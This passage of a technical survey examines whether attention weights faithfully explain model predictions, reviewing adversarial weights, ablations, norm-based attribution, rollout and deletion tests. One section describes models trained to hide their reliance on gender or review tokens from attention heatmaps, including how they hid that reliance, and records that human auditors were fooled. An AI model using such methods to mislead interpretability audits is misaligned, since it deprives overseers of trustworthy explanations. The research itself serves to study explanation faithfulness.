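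There is some evidence that LSTMs are often in the second case. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes work by Mohankumar and colleagues from 2020, who found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs tend to point in nearly the same direction. A weighted average of such vectors is much the same whatever the weights. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states apart, attention correlated well with integrated gradients. So the shuffling results reflect the LSTM's hidden states at least as much as they reflect attention.

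### Removing the most attended positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention step, even if those vectors also contain information from other words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest as in the one-head analysis, and reran the final layer. Their 24 classifiers predicted topics or review ratings, with five or ten classes. Half of them applied attention to all the words at once. The other half applied it to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith altered only the sentence weights. Within each half, some models had a recurrent encoder, some had a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the two nearest words on each side, and some had no encoder.

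Removing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even where the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 percent of documents, even though these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because any one of several sentences may be enough to identify a topic.

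They next removed weights one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared four orders of removal: by attention, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, by the product of the two, and at random. A good ranking should change the prediction after few removals. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention order still beat the random order in many cases.

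The one-head formulas explain much of this. Let $w$ be the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to the output of the attention step. The gradient with respect to a weight is then $w \cdot v_j$, and multiplying it by the weight gives the contribution $\alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j$. Attention weights have no sign, so the attention order also removes vectors that count against the winning class, and each such removal makes the decision firmer. The weakness of the gradient order is that it can start with a vector whose weight is tiny. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the first vector in the gradient order changed the class less often than removing the first in the attention order. Removing the first vector in the product order changed the class more often than removing the first in the attention order in all 24 models.

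A test that ends when the predicted class changes therefore favours signed scores. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that high weights might instead mark vectors that matter for any class. Their result is still harder to dismiss than the shuffling experiments, because it shows that another ranking performs better, not only that different weights can give the same answer.

The fraction of weights that had to be removed before the decision changed also depended on the encoder. It was very large for flat models with a recurrent encoder, which weigh hundreds of words, much smaller for convolutional models, and smaller still for models without an encoder. In models without an encoder, attention ranked vectors about as well as gradients or better, though the product of attention and gradients was often better than either.

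### Weights that a trained model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any single model would produce them. Their search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights to adjust, while the two-class prediction the search had to match is a single number.

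Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one, so a second set of weights that supports the same prediction does not make the first set false. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, writing that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention module itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class LSTM classifiers. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on the positive class. The lower four rows come from a simple network that processes each word separately and then averages the results using the weights named in each row.

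| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
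| Word-by-word network, weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The uniform-weights test checks whether a task needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs that gave every word the same weight. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets from the later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a sound filter, since shuffling the weights on such a task could hardly have hurt performance. But passing it shows only that learned weights improve accuracy, not that they rank the words correctly.

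To find out how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight different random seeds. On SST the weights hardly changed from seed to seed. On texts without a diabetes diagnosis they varied a lot, which makes the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. Any claim that two sets of weights are far apart needs this kind of baseline. The variation is also a problem for defenders of attention, because if retraining alone changes the heatmap but not the accuracy, a user can't learn from one model's heatmap which words the task requires.

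In the transplant test, the word-by-word network did better on all four datasets with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It also did better than the LSTM did with uniform weights. The LSTM's learned weights are therefore not arbitrary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter say they capture a measure of token importance "which is not model-dependent", which differs from a faithful account of one model's computation. A good list of sentiment words might also help the word-by-word network. The weights also come from a model that has read the whole text, so they can carry some of what it inferred from context.

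The last test answers their own complaint about Jain and Wallace. They trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. On IMDb, one setting produced such a model, with a mean divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, an F1 of 0.905, and predictions only 0.022 away from the original. Attention on SST was similarly easy to manipulate, but on diabetes a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they conclude that searching text by text had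 greatly exaggerated how easy it is. They also find that the adversarial weights mostly guide the word-by-word network poorly, as the last row of the table shows. Anemia is the exception, which they attribute to the skewed data and to a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid.

Jain and Wallace's central observation still holds on IMDb under the stricter design. Its implications are less clear, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways, and each model's attention could correctly describe how that model reached them. An experimenter needs to know what a model used to show that its heatmap is false.

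### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built tasks for which this is largely known. In each one, a model needs certain tokens to reach full accuracy. They declared those tokens impermissible and added a penalty to the training loss for giving them attention:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\Big)$$

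The sum is the attention mass, the total weight on the set $\mathcal{I}$ of impermissible tokens. The penalty is zero when the mass is zero and grows without limit as the mass approaches 1. If a penalised model keeps its accuracy, it must still be using the impermissible tokens despite giving them little attention weight.

Pruthi and colleagues used four tasks. The clearest is classifying Wikipedia biographies as male or female, with labels based only on pronouns. The second is classifying the sentiment of a film review with a neutral Wikipedia sentence appended, where the whole review is impermissible. The other two are distinguishing surgeons from physicians in data that tie occupation to gender, and predicting admission from reference letters that end with the student's rank. They tested a plain word-embedding model, an LSTM and BERT. In BERT, they blocked attention between permissible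 and impermissible tokens to stop information leaking between the two groups, and penalised the attention of the classification token. The table shows the BERT variant that penalises the head with the most impermissible attention, at $\lambda = 1$.

| Task | Accuracy without the tokens | Accuracy, normal training | Attention mass, normal training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention mass with penalty |
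|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | < 0.001% |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | < 0.0001% |
| Sentiment with a distractor | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | < 0.001% |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 75.9% | < 0.01% |

BERT kept its accuracy with almost no attention left on the decisive tokens. The smaller models did too on most tasks, but on sentiment the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.0 percent and the embedding model's from 70.7 to 48.4 percent, which is no better than guessing. Recurrent translation models could also shift attention away from aligned words, with some loss of translation quality. A strong penalty reduced the attention mass on those words from 20.6 to 1.1 percent and the translation score (BLEU) from 24.4 to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with uniform weights.

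The two smaller models avoided the penalty in different ways. The LSTM moved the information into neighbouring hidden states before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still identified gender correctly in over 99 percent of biographies. The embedding model cannot move information between words in this way, and the same change cut its accuracy to about 50 percent. It had instead made the vectors of the impermissible words much longer, so that a tiny weight still made a large contribution. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would help to reveal these contributions, but not the information that the LSTM had moved to other hidden states.

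They also asked three graduate students to judge the surgeon-or-physician LSTM from its heatmaps, with 50 examples for each kind of attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the penalised model, although that model also relied on gender. On a scale from 1 to 4 for whether the highlighted words drove the predictions, they gave ordinary attention 3.00 and the penalised model's deceptive attention 2.67. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00 because they were usually concentrated on one uninformative word. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the result fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

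This design proves more than the earlier ones because the model itself computes the attention weights, and the resulting heatmaps are wrong about a known dependence. The result matters most to an outside auditor, who can't take the training objective on trust. It doesn't show how often attention weights are misleading when nobody has trained the model to make them so. Before the penalty, BERT placed heavy attention on the decisive tokens in three of the four tasks.

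### Task types and transformers

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the negative results came from the choice of task. They compared single-text classification with tasks on pairs of texts and with translation, again mostly in recurrent models. Training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points from 90.7 percent on IMDb and by 41.8 points from 75.7 percent on SNLI. On one translation dataset, it lowered the BLEU score by 10.4 points from 31.3. Imposing uniform weights only after training caused larger drops on IMDb (6.3 points) and in translation (29.4 points), because the rest of the model could not adapt to them.

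Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between single-text classifiers and pair tasks by what the attention weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, each weight depends only on that text, so attention works like a gate, a component that scales its own input up or down. In a pair task, the weights on one text also depend on the other. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in pair tasks but not in single-text classifiers.

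The sentence-pair results support this less than they seem to. In the SNLI model as described, the final layer receives only the weighted average of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. With uniform weights, the final layer therefore gets no information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that information flows through the attention step, but not whether the words with the largest weights are the ones that mattered.

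A manual check has a similar limit. For each of two tasks, annotators judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant in 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With the original weights, they judged the words relevant in 84 percent of the film reviews and 98.5 percent of the examples from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering exercises. Shuffling the weights lowered the models' accuracy from 91 to 84 percent on the reviews and from 98 to 24 percent on bAbI. The relevance judgements measure plausibility. The drops in accuracy show that bAbI models depend on their weights far more than review classifiers do.

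Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights layer by layer in two transformers, BERT and a translation model. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification, where shuffling had hardly mattered for LSTMs. A transformer needs attention to combine words, and shuffling several layers disrupts all later computation. The result is therefore weak evidence about the ranking of words, because it shows only that the weights matter collectively.

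Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) got different results from a gentler intervention. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, they replaced each head's weights with that head's average over many texts, which gave a fixed pattern that did not change with the input. They applied this to BERT and two later models of the same kind, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, then froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors. Replacing every head lowered performance on six tasks by 8 percent on average, while replacing half the heads lowered it little or not at all. About 90 percent of the fixed patterns put weight on the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40 percent put most of their weight on special marker tokens. Much of the attention in these models thus follows position and provides little information about a particular text.

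The average is 8 percent, but tasks differed widely. The smaller RoBERTa model still scored fairly well without attention, because the classifier could read each word's own vector, so those scores serve as a baseline. For finding names in text, the model scored 0.57 without attention, 0.89 with fixed patterns and 0.92 with normal attention, so fixed patterns supplied nearly all of the benefit. For inference between two sentences, the scores were 0.66, 0.69 and 0.78, so about three quarters of the benefit came from weights that respond to the text. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' view that attention matters more when a task relates one text to another. Hassid and colleagues also found that models that performed better to begin with lost more, so their average may understate how much stronger models rely on text-specific weights.

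Other evidence in the dispute comes from recurrent or simpler models: Jain and Wallace's search for adversarial weights, Serrano and Smith's removals, all four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, and the study with graduate students. Serrano and Smith cautioned that attention with several heads, or in lower layers, might behave differently. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses about transformers that researchers must then confirm by methods such as ablation.

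## Measuring what each token contributes through values and layers

Replacing a model's attention weights shows whether its output depends on them, but the altered model no longer runs as it was trained to. Other studies leave the model unchanged and measure the vectors that pass through it. An attention head adds up one vector per token, so the size of each vector is a natural measure of how much that token contributed.

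### The length of a contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, started from the sum that a head computes. Position $i$ receives $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the output projection. They scored each token by the length, or norm, of its term in the sum:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

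The score differs from the attention weight only to the extent that the lengths $\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$ vary. In BERT, their standard deviation was 22 percent of the mean in an average head. In one second-layer head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction matters most for BERT's special tokens. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the classification token, the separator and punctuation marks, but that changing the separator's weight hardly affects its predictions. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens generally contribute little because their large weights go with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. They also found that rarer words have longer transformed vectors (a correlation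 of 0.75), while a word's frequency was almost unrelated to its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through their value vectors, which attention heatmaps don't show. Still, since vector lengths have a typical spread of 22 percent, an ordinary word with twice another's weight will usually contribute more.

Kobayashi and colleagues checked attention weights and norms against human word alignments. For each word of a German-to-English translation, they picked the source word with the highest score and compared the pairs with the reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with attention weights and 25.0 with norms, averaged over five training runs. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. The norms also did better than the gradient method of Ding and colleagues, whose results Bastings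 and Filippova had cited as evidence against attention.

These figures depend on choosing the right layer and the right word. They apply to the word that the decoder has just read. For the word it is about to produce, the best-layer errors were 47.7 and 41.4. Choosing the layer with the largest average contribution gave the best result for the word just read but an error of 83.0 for the word about to be produced, so a user without a reference alignment can't safely rely on this rule. A reference alignment also records which words correspond in meaning, and these may not be the words the model used.

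As in the one-head analysis, the length of a contribution doesn't show its sign. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. If one token adds a vector and another adds its opposite, they have no net effect on the output, but both may get high scores.

Yu and Ha (2026) argue in *Warranted Attention* that whether $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ helps a prediction depends on its direction, on the other items and on the later computation. They multiply each such term by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1, computed from the query and the key. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they treated whole passages as the items. The average gate was 0.888 for passages that supported the answer, 0.505 for hard distractors and 0.467 for random ones. Despite this clear separation, the rate of selecting unsupported passages fell only from 22.7 to 22.2 percent.

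### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little information. Softmax encourages sinks because it makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is relevant. The head can still produce an output close to zero by putting most of its weight on a token with a short value vector.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to a later word, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives contributions of 0.09 and 0.20. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as nine times as important as the word, although it contributes less than half as much. Removing the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and rescaling the other weights creates a new error, because a head that moved almost no information then looks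 as influential as one that moved a lot.

Sinks take up a large share of the attention in some language models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured an average of 46.7 percent on the first token, and 83 percent in layer 21. They then trained models with a gate after each head's weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sigma(W_\theta x_i) \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

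The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. If the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing regardless of its weights, so it no longer needs a sink. The first token's share fell to 4.8 percent on average and to 4 percent in layer 21. The gate also improved the models. It lowered the perplexity of a model with 15 billion parameters from 6.03 to 5.76, where lower perplexity means better text prediction.

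Gating removes a major distortion from attention heatmaps but adds another factor that the heatmaps omit. Token $j$ now contributes $W_O(\sigma(W_\theta x_i) \odot \alpha_{ij} v_j)$. A single gate for the whole head doesn't change the ranking of tokens within that head, but a head whose gate is nearly closed should count for little in an average over heads. A separate gate for each component, which Qiu and colleagues found to work best, can also change the ranking within a head.

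Not all sinks are empty. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, some patches of plain background attract much attention and have unusually large activations. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, look for influential tokens partly with a form of value-weighted attention that they call write mass:

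$$\text{WriteMass}(j) = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert^2$$

Squaring the length favours long vectors more strongly than Kobayashi and colleagues' norm does. Hong and colleagues found signs that the features of tokens with these long vectors describe the image as a whole, such as its lighting and rough layout. When they inserted tokens built from such features into an unmodified image generator, FID, a standard measure of error in generated images, fell slightly from 20.5 to 20.1. A saliency map that highlights such a patch would correctly show where the information came from, but the information would not be about that part of the picture.

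### Residual connections and layer normalisation

After the heads have added their output to the residual stream, a step called the residual connection, BERT applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each component. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that one can still split the result exactly into one vector per token. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the sum before normalisation, token $j$'s part of the output is

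$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

where $m$ is the mean over components, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. A constant vector is left over, which belongs to no token.

They used this split to calculate the share of a position's new vector that comes from other positions, dividing the length of that part by the combined length of both parts. The result depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

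| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and actual residual vectors | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

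Each attention block in BERT mostly preserves the vectors it receives, although judging by attention weights alone, it seems to rebuild them almost entirely from context. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this preservation is why researchers can discard many learned attention patterns without much harm, as Hassid and colleagues later did with half the heads.

Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81.2 percent of a position's vector, only about 8 percent of the original vector would remain after the last layer. This crude calculation ignores the feed-forward networks, but the result is not far from the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients. A low mixing ratio in a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the position still represents its own word, so scoring the input tokens requires combining the layers.

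### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$ and give the residual connection half of the total:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each position keeping its own vector. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices, $R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$. This multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to a final position and adds up the products. Attention flow instead treats the shares as capacities and computes a maximum flow for each token.

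Take a text of three tokens and a model with two layers that makes its prediction at position 3. In the first layer, every position gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three tokens. In the second, position 3 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After averaging with the identity matrix, position 3 takes shares of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 from the three positions below it, and their own shares of token 2 are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The rollout score for token 2 is therefore

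$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.45$$

In attention flow, the smaller of the two edge capacities limits each path, so the score for token 2 is $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8$.

| | Last-layer attention weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The last layer's attention weights rank token 1 highest. Rollout and flow both rank it lowest, because by the second layer position 1 also contains a good deal of information from token 2. Flow scores don't sum to 1, because each token's flow is computed separately with the network's full capacity available.

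Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each set of scores with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, the correlation for raw weights was 0.69. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, they used input gradients as the comparison, and no method scored above 0.14 in any layer they reported.

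They also warned that left-to-right masking biases both methods towards early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that rollout assigns to it. Attention sinks make this bias much stronger. If every later token gave 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token, the average Qiu and colleagues reported, rollout would move about 23 percent of the remaining share to the first token at each layer. After 28 layers, the first token would hold more than 99.9 percent of the rollout score, whatever the text.

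Rollout can lose information without masking too. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure how far the rows of a rollout matrix differ by

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert R_{ij} - R_{kj} \rvert$$

They prove that if $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row, so the scores hardly depend on the position being explained. In the extreme case where all positions in a layer attend in the same way, that layer at least halves the differences between rows. Twelve such layers would reduce them to less than a four-thousandth of their original size. In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from blood measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. The rankings agreed with those of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, for some of the top variables but only weakly overall.

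Because rollout uses no information from the output layer, it also gives the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers.

### Better scores within each layer

Several methods keep rollout's multiplication but replace the attention weights with better estimates of what passes between positions. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the norm-based split to the end of the layer. After the attention block, BERT applies a feed-forward network, a second residual connection and a second layer normalisation. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network's direct contribution and passes token $j$'s vector $\tilde z_{i \leftarrow j}$ through the second normalisation:

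$$c_{ij} = \left\lVert g_{\tilde z_i^+}(\tilde z_{i \leftarrow j}) \right\rVert$$

Here $\tilde z_i^+$ is the full vector that enters the second normalisation.

On a BERT sentiment classifier, the rank correlation with gradient times input was −0.11 for rolled-out attention weights and 0.77 for GlobEnc. Including value vectors alone raised the correlation to 0.44, and adding the actual residual vectors raised it to 0.73. Adding only the first layer normalisation then lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it again. Accounting for more of the layer can therefore lower the correlation if a part that offsets another is left out. As in the earlier comparisons of attention with gradients, agreement does not show that either score is correct.

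Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using length at all. A long vector may point away from the output, and a few components of BERT's vectors are so large that they dominate the length. Their method, ALTI, scores token $j$ by how close its vector $T_i(x_j)$ lies to the attention block's output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

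The subscript 1 means that absolute differences are added up instead of squared. Suppose three tokens contribute $(2, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, which sum to the output $(2, 1)$. ALTI gives them scores of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The second and third vectors have the same length, but the second token scores 0 because its vector points against the output.

Ferrando and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.074 with rollout of attention weights and 0.317 with ALTI. To isolate the effect of direction, they also compared two Euclidean measures. Ranking tokens by their vectors' distance from the output gave a drop of 0.300, while ranking them by vector length gave 0.134. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for direction. ALTI still has trouble when contributions cancel.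 If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 along a single direction, the output is 1, and both vectors are so far from the output that they score zero.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included the feed-forward network by running the layer again. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head of one layer and measures how far the layer's output at position $i$ turns:

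$$c_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde x_i,\; \tilde x_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value vector. This small ablation leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the sum loses exactly $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, and no other token gains weight as it would if token $j$ were removed from the text.

They tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines a masked word. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" determines that the masked word is "do". BERT filled in 96 percent of the masked words correctly, so it must have used the cues, but its raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying them. They then combined each method's scores across layers by rollout and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation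 was −0.10 for attention weights, 0.19 for value-weighted attention, 0.17 for ALTI, −0.01 for GlobEnc and 0.26 for Value Zeroing.

These correlations are low even for the best method. Rollout had reached 0.71 on a similar task in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, so a good result in one model is little guarantee of a good result in another. GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients on sentiment but failed here, so how well a method does also depends heavily on the test.

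### Carrying whole vectors to the output

Rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it on, a weakness that better scores within each layer cannot fix. Suppose a position holds the vector $(1, 1)$, the sum of $(1, 0)$ from one token and $(0, 1)$ from another, and a head in the next layer reads only the second component. The head receives only the second token's information, but rollout credits both tokens equally.

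Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position and passing all of them through the model. If $x_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $j$'s vector that comes from input token $k$, the heads add

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}$$

to the corresponding part at position $i$. DecompX splits the layer normalisations as before and shares out the models' constant terms, or biases, among the tokens. In the feed-forward network, it replaces each unit's nonlinear function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output for the actual input. Finally it carries the vectors through the classifier, where they become numbers that sum to the score of each class:

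$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

Unlike norm-based scores, these scores have a sign and refer to a particular class. Contributions with opposite signs also cancel, as they do in the model.

On the same film-review dataset, but with tokens masked instead of removed, the predicted class's probability fell by an average of 0.307 for GlobEnc, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.627 for DecompX. Leaving out the classifier worsened DecompX's results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. Modarressi and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa classifiers because they lacked the resources to evaluate larger language models.

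Approximating the activation function with a straight line can hide a token's effect. Suppose a unit that outputs zero for any negative input receives 2 from one token and −3 from another. The total is −1, so the unit outputs zero and neither token gets any credit, even though the output would have been 2 without the second token.

All the methods in this section also treat the attention weights as given. They credit a token for the information that a head takes from it, but not for its effect on the weights themselves. In Vashishth and colleagues' sentence-inference model, where the second sentence affected only the weights, a decomposition of the value vectors would give that sentence no credit. Gradients do include this effect, through the softmax term in the one-head formula.

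## Deletion tests that compare attention with gradients

Researchers mostly use deletion tests to check whether gradients are more accurate than attention in practice. They rank the input tokens by each method's scores, remove the highest-ranked tokens and measure how much the output changes.

### The main metrics

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are a pair of tests for classifiers. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class $c$, and let $r_b$ be the top $b$ percent of tokens according to some method. For a single value of $b$, the definitions that Eggen and colleagues use come down to

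$$\text{comp}_b = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r_b), \qquad \text{suff}_b = f_c(x) - f_c(r_b)$$

Suppose a model assigns a class a probability of 0.90. That probability falls to 0.30 when the top-ranked fifth of the tokens is removed and to 0.80 when only those tokens are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.10. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

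For generated text, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the top-$k$ drop. The input $X$ consists of sources, which can be tokens, sentences or passages, and $Y$ is the text that the model generated from it:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ sources})$$

The top-$k$ drop checks only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks all the scores together. The experimenter keeps a random subset of the sources, measures the probability of $Y$, and repeats this many times. If $v_i$ is 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes, and $\tau_i$ is the source's saliency score, then

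$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(Y \mid X, v^{(j)})\big\}_j,\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_j\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the random subsets $v^{(j)}$. The LDS assumes that effects add up, which they often don't. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and no set of fixed scores can predict that.

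Signed scores have an advantage in these tests. If we treat the score as a probability in the three-token example from the analysis of one head, ranking by attention gives a comprehensiveness of −0.63, while ranking by contribution gives 0.54.

### Deleted inputs are unlike normal ones

As Bastings and Filippova point out, the main weakness of deletion tests, which ablation scores share, is that the probability may drop because the altered text is strange rather than because an important word is gone. Comparing each method with random deletion helps, since all of them remove the same number of tokens, but the control is incomplete because deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting a comma.

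Experimenters have tried to make deletion less disruptive. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages the results of cutting the token out, setting the attention paid to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head.

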